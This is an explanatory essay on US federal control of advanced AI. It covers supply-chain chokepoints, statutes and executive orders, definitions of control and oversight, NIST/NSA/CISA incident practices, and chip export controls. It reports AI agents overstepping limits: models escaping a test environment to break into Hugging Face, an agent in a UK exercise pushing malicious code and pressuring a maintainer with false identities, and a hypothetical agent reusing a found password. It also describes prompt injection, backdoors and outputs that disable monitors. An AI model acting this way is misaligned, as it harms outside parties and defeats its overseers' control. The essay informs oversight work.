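# Whether the US government should control advanced AI, and what control of AI means

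## Who could control advanced AI, and at what points

In current policy debates, "advanced AI" mostly means frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. A small number of companies build them, and the American ones with the most computing power are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Control over such a model is, roughly, the ability to set attainable goals for it and reliably achieve them. Developers, chipmakers, cloud companies, customers and governments each hold part of that control. Whether the US federal government should hold more of it is disputed. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and the executive branch has been acting without one.

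The dispute is fairly new. In September 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observed that the choice between state and federal rules for AI had only recently become a practical matter. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to reserve their strongest hacking models for vetted partners. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), about 50 organisations used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown software flaws, and the model wrote working attacks on its own. Defenders can use such findings to fix the flaws, but officials feared misuse, meaning harm done by a person who directs an AI system to do it.

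In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Nobody had directed them to do this. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) found 35 documents about the incident from 18 publishers.

### From chips to use

Nvidia and a few rivals design the chips used to build frontier models, but the factories that make the chips depend on even fewer suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory,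 scores 8,100, with the Taiwanese firm TSMC doing close to nine-tenths of the work. The use of frontier models scores only about 1,150, the same as a market split equally among eight or nine firms.

Cen and colleagues measured concentration by counting ties between organisations in some 13,000 public documents, rather than by market share. They too found that hardware was the most concentrated layer, though they ranked models second. Their search started from 36 model developers, which may partly explain why models ranked so high.

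Whoever can withhold AI chips, or the machines that make them, can delay someone else's next model. The US government can do this mostly through export licences, since American antitrust law does not reach the foreign firms at the main bottlenecks in the supply chain. Withholding supplies is also slow to work, because it does not affect models a rival has already trained.

Most of the chips end up in data centres with American owners. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A cloud company can turn a customer away, keep records of its large computing jobs, or cut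 it off. States also have some control through electricity. In August 2026 xAI, now SpaceXAI, agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator, which has no specific responsibility for AI, to remove all its temporary turbines by July 2027.

The next point of control is the training run. The developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, images and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It then refines the model by rewarding the outputs it wants and penalising the others. The developer has more influence than anyone else over how the model will behave. A government can set conditions at this point because a training run of that size is hard to hide. The rules so far have set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume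 that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶, until the Trump administration revoked it.

These training thresholds become less useful as methods improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The computing needed to train a model with a given capability would therefore fall from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that none of these thresholds imposes a duty on the use of a model, although developers can now get more capability out of the same model by letting it compute for longer on each task.

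Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, says a few chips are enough, compared with 10,000 or 100,000 for training. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a government demanded that a company delete a dangerous model, other governments might be unable to verify that every copy was gone.

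So it matters a great deal whether the developer keeps or publishes the weights. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model, which people now download more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites this as a release that the company cannot reverse, and adds that users have retrained thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards.

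A developer that does not release a model's weights sells access to the model. Customers send requests to servers that the company runs or rents. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can then monitor usage, limit its rate, shut out a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The host can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. A government that needs to act quickly on a closed model can therefore go to one company, as the Commerce Department did with its export order to Anthropic in June 2026.

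Developers also use models internally before any release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies this as an area where outsiders know especially little. The models that broke into Hugging Face were at that stage, so a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered them.

Users come last, and OpenAI alone has around a billion of them. Many users reach the model through another company's product. Some hand whole tasks to agents, which are models with added software that lets them plan, browse, write code and act with little supervision. The business that deploys an agent decides which accounts and tools it can reach, and the user sets its task, so each can prevent actions that the developer never sees. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules at this stage and found that fifteen already had commercial technology in production. But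 Ansari assumed that whoever runs the model cooperates, and judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

### The candidates

The president directs the federal agencies, but they have different powers over AI. The Commerce Department issues export licences and houses the government's AI testing centre, known for most of 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Pentagon buys AI and negotiates the terms of its use. The Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that deceive consumers. Officials sometimes disagree about who is in charge. *AI+ Government* (Axios, June 2026) reported a clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. It described the administration as intervening case by case, with few published standards.

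Congress can write binding rules, fund agencies and summon executives to testify. It had mostly argued about jurisdiction over AI. In August, Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) criticized members for failing to settle on a federal framework and instead fighting over whether states should keep the right to legislate. After the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect more congressional oversight in the coming year.

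Courts cannot take up a question until somebody sues, but they can then rule that an agency or a president never had the power they used.

States pass their own laws, and their attorneys general enforce them. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS compared state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

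Developers have the most direct control over a model, but at least one of them says publicly that it should not decide alone. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and that the federal government has things no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence. OpenAI also has a financial interest in federal rules, since one federal rulebook would be cheaper to follow than many state ones. Developers have less power when they rent their computers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the big cloud providers as possible "quasi-regulators", because laboratories that rent from them depend on them for training, deployment and security monitoring.

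Private auditors, a newer idea, check from outside whether a company's safety controls work. Several developers have promised the White House that they will hire one. On their own, auditors can only inspect and report. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a stronger option, a public-private regulator modeled on the agency that oversees American stockbrokers.

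Foreign governments also have some control over advanced AI. The Netherlands has jurisdiction over ASML and Taiwan over TSMC, and the EU sets conditions for models on its market. China has strong developers, and the US government cannot recall the open-weight models they have published. China may itself restrict access to its best models. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* describes meetings in which Chinese officials and technology companies discussed banning their export.

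### Statutes, executive orders and promises

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. It can bind both companies and the government. It stays in force until another statute repeals it or a court rules that it violates the Constitution.

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. It can have the force of law, but only if it draws on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). To decide whether a president had the power to act, judges use a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against what Congress wants.

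Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden based the 2023 reporting rule for large training runs on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Because the rule came from an executive order, his successor could cancel it without asking Congress.

Courts can enforce these limits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a 1977 emergency-powers statute did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as saying that the president "must identify clear congressional authorization" for a power that broad. A company that contested a federal order about its AI models could raise the same objection.

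A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law requires a company to make, and breaking it carries no automatic penalty. It can still cause trouble later, so the law firm WilmerHale advises clients to make sure their commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The opposite worry is that the promises are not really voluntary. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the libertarian Cato Institute points out that a senior official has talked of using export controls against companies that do not "cooperate". Cato adds that nobody has said which agency judges whether a company has kept its word, or by what standard.

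### Four tests for the right agent

Whether a body is the right one to control a particular point in the chain depends on four things. It needs legal authority to act, from the Constitution, a statute or a contract. It needs to be able to tell what a model can do, early enough to act on that knowledge. It needs the means to make its decisions change who runs the model or how they run it. And it needs to be accountable to somebody, such as voters, a court, Congress or a board, who can demand its reasons and overrule it.

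No single body has all the relevant knowledge. Developers know how they trained a model and what it did in their own tests, while the government knows more about what hostile states are attempting. Critics of the present administration press hardest on accountability. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* objects that the executive can use export controls as an opaque "kill switch" and proposes that Congress write limits into the law.

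A body can have the legal authority to control a technology without understanding it well enough to control it effectively. In the 1990s, the US government had the authority to restrict exports of powerful computers, and it set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. But it didn't understand well enough how fast chips were improving. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, while the controls became less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries.

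## What it means to control an AI system

Whether American officials "controlled" powerful computers in the 1990s depends on the definition of control. Many writers on AI warn that people will lose control of it but don't explain what control is. Existing definitions differ on who has control and when it has been lost.

### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest definition of control, which is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper also requires that the goals depend on somebody's action, so nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever people do. A lottery winner doesn't control the lottery either, because nobody can reliably win a fair draw.

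Anyone who sets a goal needs a means of achieving it. A delivery company's means include its trucks, routes, pay and rules. Its drivers have their own goals and make most decisions on the road, but the company can still control whether parcels arrive on time. Governments usually control AI indirectly in this way, because other people build and run it. An AI agent can be part of somebody's means, like the truck. Chin and colleagues also allow that a sufficiently goal-directed agent can set goals itself, like the driver, whether or not it is conscious.

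One argument is that controlling an AI system requires four things, including the ability to choose goals and change them later. A company that spends heavily on an AI system built for one purpose may no longer be able to afford to pursue a different one.

Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns on the heating if needed and measures again. An agency that reviews AI models might test a model, judge the risk, order a change and test again. The loop fails if any step fails. Good decisions also depend on understanding the system being controlled. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that a good regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates.

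Control also needs "requisite variety", Ashby's term for having enough different responses to deal with whatever might go wrong. Suppose 12 problems can arise, a regulator has three possible responses, and any one response leads to a different result for each problem. If only one result is acceptable, each response can produce it for at most one problem, so at least nine of the 12 problems will end badly, whichever responses the regulator chooses.

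Speed and willingness matter as much as the number of responses. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, and when an incident happened outside those hours, it had to call on France and Italy. A heating system that could cope with a blizzard will still fail if its owner never lets it run at full power. A regulator with the legal power to block a model could likewise fail to do so if it had no staff at weekends or no political permission to use that power.

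Finally, the goals of everyone and everything involved must be sufficiently aligned. A company loses control of a delivery if its driver steals the load, however well the driver controls the truck. Rewarding the wrong measurement can also cause misalignment. The bank Wells Fargo was accused of pushing staff so hard to open additional accounts for customers that they set up fake ones. Similarly, if a government rewarded AI companies for the number of safety tests they completed, the companies might run many tests without making their systems much safer.

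These requirements can conflict. Detailed instructions keep a driver in line with the company's wishes but leave less room to deal with a closed road. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci describes a "control paradox", in which an organisation may have to give up some control over details to keep control of its larger aims. By the same reasoning, a government that dictated every step of a developer's safety work could leave the developer less able to respond to unforeseen dangers.

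Chin and colleagues also express control as a function, f(g, s), which returns "yes" when a system s can reliably achieve a goal g. Somebody controls g if they have at least one system that can reliably achieve it. They may not control another goal, h, even if h is a step towards g. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost his ship and his life, while the surviving passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still reached America. A statement about control therefore needs to specify who has control and over which goal.

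This definition's weak point is that "plausibly" and "reliably" have no fixed meaning. Chin and colleagues leave their meaning to the context and to whoever sets the goal. A developer whose agents stay within bounds 99 times in 100 could call that control, but a person whose computer an agent entered the other time would disagree.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control more narrowly, as preventing failures before or during a system's operation, through technical limits or through the people who run it. The paper distinguishes this from oversight, which happens either afterwards or at the level of management and policy. Oversight finds failures, corrects them or gives people a reason to avoid future ones.

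Limiting which websites an agent can visit is control, and so is requiring a person to approve each payment. Accident reports, appeals and liability for damage are oversight. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is also oversight, because finding a weakness does not remove it. Oversight can prevent harm only if somebody then uses a control.

A control that someone defeated is also different from one that never existed. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and a user retrains it to comply, the developer had a control and it failed. The distinction matters when investigators ask what the developer should have done differently.

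Companies often say that an AI system has a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves or can stop what it does. Manheim and Homewood do not accept this alone as evidence of control, because the person has to notice a failure, understand it and act in time. An engineer can test code that a language model has written, but supervising each change to a complex program as the model makes it achieves little, because even the program's developers often cannot tell what a change will do. Other systems run too fast for a person to intervene.

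Human approval can fail even when there is plenty of time. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler called the "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people read as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. The company fired its chief executive. Chin and colleagues cite reports that a generative AI tool had produced the slogan. Seven people took part in the four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. Somebody reportedly added the slogan afterward without seeking new approval.

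Oversight after the fact works best when somebody can undo the damage. Banks can reverse some fraudulent payments that they catch late, but a developer cannot take back published model weights.

Under this narrower definition, most of what a government does about AI is oversight, because laws, licences and orders are all policy. When the Commerce Department's export order took two Claude models offline in June 2026, the department set the requirement, but Anthropic ran the models. Under the broader definition, the department also controlled whether the models stayed available, if it could rely on Anthropic to obey. The broader definition is more useful for deciding who should control AI, because under the narrower one the answer would nearly always be whoever runs the servers. But the narrower one is useful for checking whether anybody can carry out an order, without which the order has no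 effect.

### Meaningful human control

Neither definition requires anyone to be responsible. A company could reliably achieve its goals with AI even if nobody there could answer for the results. Debates over autonomous weapons produced a more demanding standard, "meaningful human control". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

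One proposed condition for control, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A weapon that cannot tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one would fail this condition even if an officer approved every launch.

The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used the system, understands what it can do, and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. An officer who approves launches with no idea how the weapon selects its targets would not qualify.

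A fast, automatic system could meet both of these conditions without anyone operating it from moment to moment, as long as it responded to the right reasons and a well-informed person answered for its use. Tracking is harder to apply when the people involved want different things, as a developer and a military customer might, because somebody must first decide whose reasons count.

### What the US government counts as a control incident

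On October 16, 2026, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing centre. The others were the NSA, short for National Security Agency, and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document introduced the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for all AI.

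According to the National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits, which may be implicit, that their operator has set on the task or to preserve human oversight. The agencies' examples include contacting outsiders, making unauthorised payments and moving machinery in unauthorised ways. The agencies call an event a "near-miss" if it stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

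The agencies consider an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An attacker can direct an agent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, an email or other text the agent reads. An attacker can also tamper with a model to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In both cases the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, even though its operator never wanted it.

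In a control incident, the AI system itself causes the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. CISA had previously concentrated on AI as a target. SecurityWeek describes an earlier CISA exercise on incidents that threatened the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems and the systems and data connected with them.

If an attacker hijacked an agent, investigators need to find the attacker and close the way in. If no attacker was involved, they need to work out why the agent departed from its task and whether similar agents would do the same. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a related distinction in its general guidance, with separate parts for cybersecurity incidents and for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

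Investigators may need some time to learn which kind of incident they are dealing with, since any of the thousands of documents an agent can read might contain a hidden instruction. The victim may not care which kind it is. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects to the exclusion of injected actions. The executive also complains that the practices are written for developers, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four big developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but this complaint is partly fair. The practices tell developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, but offer those people little help in detecting an intrusion themselves.

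The practices begin before a training run or test, when developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway and have a quick way to stop it. They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

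While the agent runs, developers should monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. They should place "canaries", or tripwires, to catch agents that have left their intended bounds. They should also test their monitors by attacking them, because a model's output might contain something designed to disable the monitor reading it.

After an incident, the developer should shut down the agent, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence, including the model weights if the investigation needs them. Before restarting, it should check that its improved controls would have caught the same behaviour, for example by replaying the incident. If the incident happened during training, the developer must take care that the fix does not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. The last three practices are about informing the affected parties, the government and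 the public.

All this concerns a developer's control over its own agents. The practices are voluntary, and they give the government some information but no power to stop a training run. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, nevertheless expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company has behaved reasonably and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

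### One agent, four definitions

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to check a year of supplier invoices by morning. Some delivery records are missing, so the agent uses a supplier's password it finds in an old email to log in to the supplier's system, copies the records and finishes an accurate report on time. Nobody had authorised it to enter that system or thought to forbid it.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action in the real world. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so these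 results don't show how often products on sale would fail.

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the company with the invoices controlled the goal of getting an accurate report, but not the goal of getting it without entering other people's systems, if it had that goal. The supplier lost control over who could read its records. More than one of the four requirements failed. The company relied on the agent to follow a rule that nobody had stated, nothing detected the login, and nobody was awake to stop it.

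Manheim and Homewood would say that a control failed only if the company had put a barrier in place, such as confining the agent to its own network, and the agent found a way round it. Without a barrier, the company had no control in place. A manager who reads the agent's log at nine o'clock is exercising oversight. The manager can warn the supplier, who can change the password, but neither can undo the copying.

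The agent fails the tracking condition because it did not respond to an obvious moral reason against logging in, namely that the supplier had not consented. Whether the case meets the tracing condition depends on what the people involved understood. It does if an engineer knew that the agent could find and use passwords, recognised the responsibility and gave it access to the company's email anyway, because that engineer can be held responsible for the result. If everyone believed that the agent could only read invoices, nobody can be held responsible and the case fails the condition.

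The US agencies would count the login as a control incident if it is significant enough, because nobody told the AI system to log in and the limit it broke does not have to be explicit. If the supplier's system had rejected the password, the attempt would probably be a near-miss. The practices are written mainly for training and testing, but the agencies say they may also apply to businesses that deploy agents.

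Now suppose one of the invoices contained hidden text telling the agent to log in. The company has still lost control in the broad sense, and the agent still fails the tracking condition. But the login is no longer a control incident, because an attacker instructed it. Either way, an outsider has entered the supplier's system and taken its records. A government tally that counted only control incidents would therefore understate how often agents do things their operators do not want.

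### The model, the company and the outcome

People who call for government control of AI may mean control over how a model behaves, over the company that builds or runs it, or over outcomes society cares about, such as fair trials and a reliable electricity supply. Achieving one kind of control does not guarantee the others.

A government can control an AI company without controlling its models, because the company may not be able to control them itself. Congress could require OpenAI to keep unreleased models inside their test environments, and OpenAI could try its best to comply, but the models might still get out, as they did in July. The threat of a fine would give the company a reason to try harder, but nobody has invented a reliable way to contain the models. Researchers are working on technical methods for containing untrusted models, though Manheim and Homewood think it is far from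 clear that these will ever be robust.

Conversely, a developer may control its model very well while the government has little control over the developer. If officials object to what the developer wants, a perfectly obedient model makes their problem worse. The government's lack of control is most obvious with foreign companies, because the US can deny them chips but cannot easily tell them how to train a model. Non-proliferation, which aims to keep AI from spreading to more countries or groups, is a separate task. Even if it succeeds, those who already have the technology could fail to control it.

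State control of the organisation that uses AI also does not guarantee a good outcome. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag "high-risk" applicants for benefits, and no private company obstructed them. The system discriminated against some groups, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

Outcomes can go wrong even when every model does what its user asks. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts, which face AI-generated evidence that is easy to produce but hard to check. Scientific publishing has a similar problem with mass-produced papers, and one large online archive now accepts survey articles in computer science only after they pass peer review elsewhere. The developers may have full control of their models in these cases, but the courts and editors lack the capacity to deal with the material, which is a failure of requisite variety.

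Dependence on a few suppliers creates another risk. In late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for an estimated 88% of businesses' use of language models through direct connections to a developer's servers. A fault in one developer's models could cause problems at thousands of companies on the same day, including those that supervise their own agents carefully.

On the other hand, people can lose control of a model and still avoid harm. In the British test, the agent escaped its limits but the maintainer rejected its code. A bank that can reverse fraudulent payments has some protection whether a person or an agent made them. Governments already have considerable control over courts, banks and power companies, so for some risks, strengthening these institutions may be easier than controlling the models. That approach helps little against harm that happens too quickly to stop and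 cannot be reversed.

### Whether anyone has control, and whether they should

Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021), who argues that people never had control of AI. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who extend the point to politics and public debate. On this view, such systems follow their own internal logic, and outsiders can disturb them but never command them. Watson and Brezovec instead recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works and shaping the conditions around it.

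Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they call control. A delivery company also observes its drivers and shapes their conditions, and its parcels get delivered. Chin and colleagues accept that nobody has absolute control over anything, but a person with partial control can still lose some of it. This is a good answer to the claim that all control is an illusion.

People may turn out to have very little control over advanced AI. Manheim and Homewood cite Brcic and Yampolskiy (2023), who argue that controlling frontier AI is fundamentally impossible, and Mitchell and colleagues (2025), who conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems. If they are right, the most important control is over whether developers build such systems at all, and a government may be better placed to exercise it than any single developer competing with others.

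The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) questions the assumption that control is good. He argues that self-control is usually good but control over others can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AI might be wrong too. Vacek (2023) replies that people should have limited but considerable control over AI. Chin and colleagues avoid part of the dispute, because in their account people can keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling every AI system.

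Their definition of control doesn't require the goals to be good, so a tyrant who reliably gets what he wants counts as being in control. They point out that voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, while a government can use AI to restrain its voters, for instance by limiting what they can say. More government control over AI could therefore leave the public with less control over the government.

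## What non-proliferation controls in nuclear material and AI chips

Non-proliferation means keeping a capability from spreading. It is a different aim from control, although a government can pursue both at once, as the United States did with nuclear technology after 1945. People who want similar rules for AI do not always say which aim they have in mind.

### A monopoly at home and inspectors abroad

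The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government control over who in the country held fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and what they did with it. The act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all of this material and nearly every plant able to produce it in quantity. The commission could make weapons only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. Private companies could not run their own reactors until 1954, when Congress allowed it under licence.

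The same act tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons through secrecy. It cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. According to CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, President Truman and many of his aides ignored their scientific advisers and convinced themselves that the Soviet Union would need decades to build a bomb. Although Washington had complete control of the American programme, it could not hold back other countries for long. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952.

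Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five countries that had tested one before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, all members get access to peaceful nuclear technology, much of it through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy told CyberScoop that most states join the agency "for the carrots", such as help with radiotherapy and power plants.

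The IAEA checks a country's promise not to build nuclear weapons by accounting for its nuclear material. The country declares the material and the places that hold it, and operators record what enters, leaves or changes form. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material to check it against the records, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They are looking for enough missing material to make a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. After Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme was discovered in the 1990s, the agency added a protocol that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites in countries that accept it.

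Nuclear controls rely on the fact that a bomb needs material that is scarce and hard to make. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that control is also easier because nuclear power does not require enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. A country can therefore accept reactor fuel and promise to do neither, and inspectors can watch for either activity.

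The results are fairly good by the treaty's own standard, since only nine states have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first one was built. But the inspectors have no say over how those nine guard their weapons or when they would use them. The system has also required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

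### Export controls on chips

Chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium because they are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The US government relies on export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers by granting or refusing licences. It has no treaty or international inspectorate for chips.

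BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied to their foreign subsidiaries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

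In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and, for the first time, an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule never took full effect, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips rented access to them abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing power to customers in China.

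A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts this trade. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre that already serves such customers above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

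The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers, and notes that BIS has now formally abolished the control on model weights. Commerce can still control models by other means, as its June 2026 order about two Claude models showed.

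BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and had asked Congress for a statute to cover remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's powers on an uncertain legal basis. BIS also maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. The National Law Review expects this to surprise many companies in the region.

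It is also unclear which officials are responsible. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

### What has reached China

Many advanced chips have reached China despite four years of controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips arrived there through 2025, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). The range is wide, as one would expect for smuggled goods. Even the low figure would fill almost three clusters of 100,000 chips, each about the size used for a large frontier training run, if one developer could gather the chips in one place.

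The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. This falls within Epoch AI's range, though the two estimates may not cover the same period.

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming firm. Trade records show it bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. US officials suspect it of passing chips on to Chinese buyers. Megaspeed says it complies with the law and has cooperated with American inspections.

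The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and its officials visited the company in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month, but a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission. The Justice and Commerce departments confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Prosecutors have charged 17 people across six investigations into chip smuggling.

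Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, says he has another kind of evidence. He says that a chip leaves a faint pattern in the weights of any model trained on it, and that he found the pattern of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not let China buy, in models published by four Chinese developers. Even if he is right, this would not prove smuggling, because the pattern might identify the type of chip but not its location, and the developers could have rented the chips abroad.

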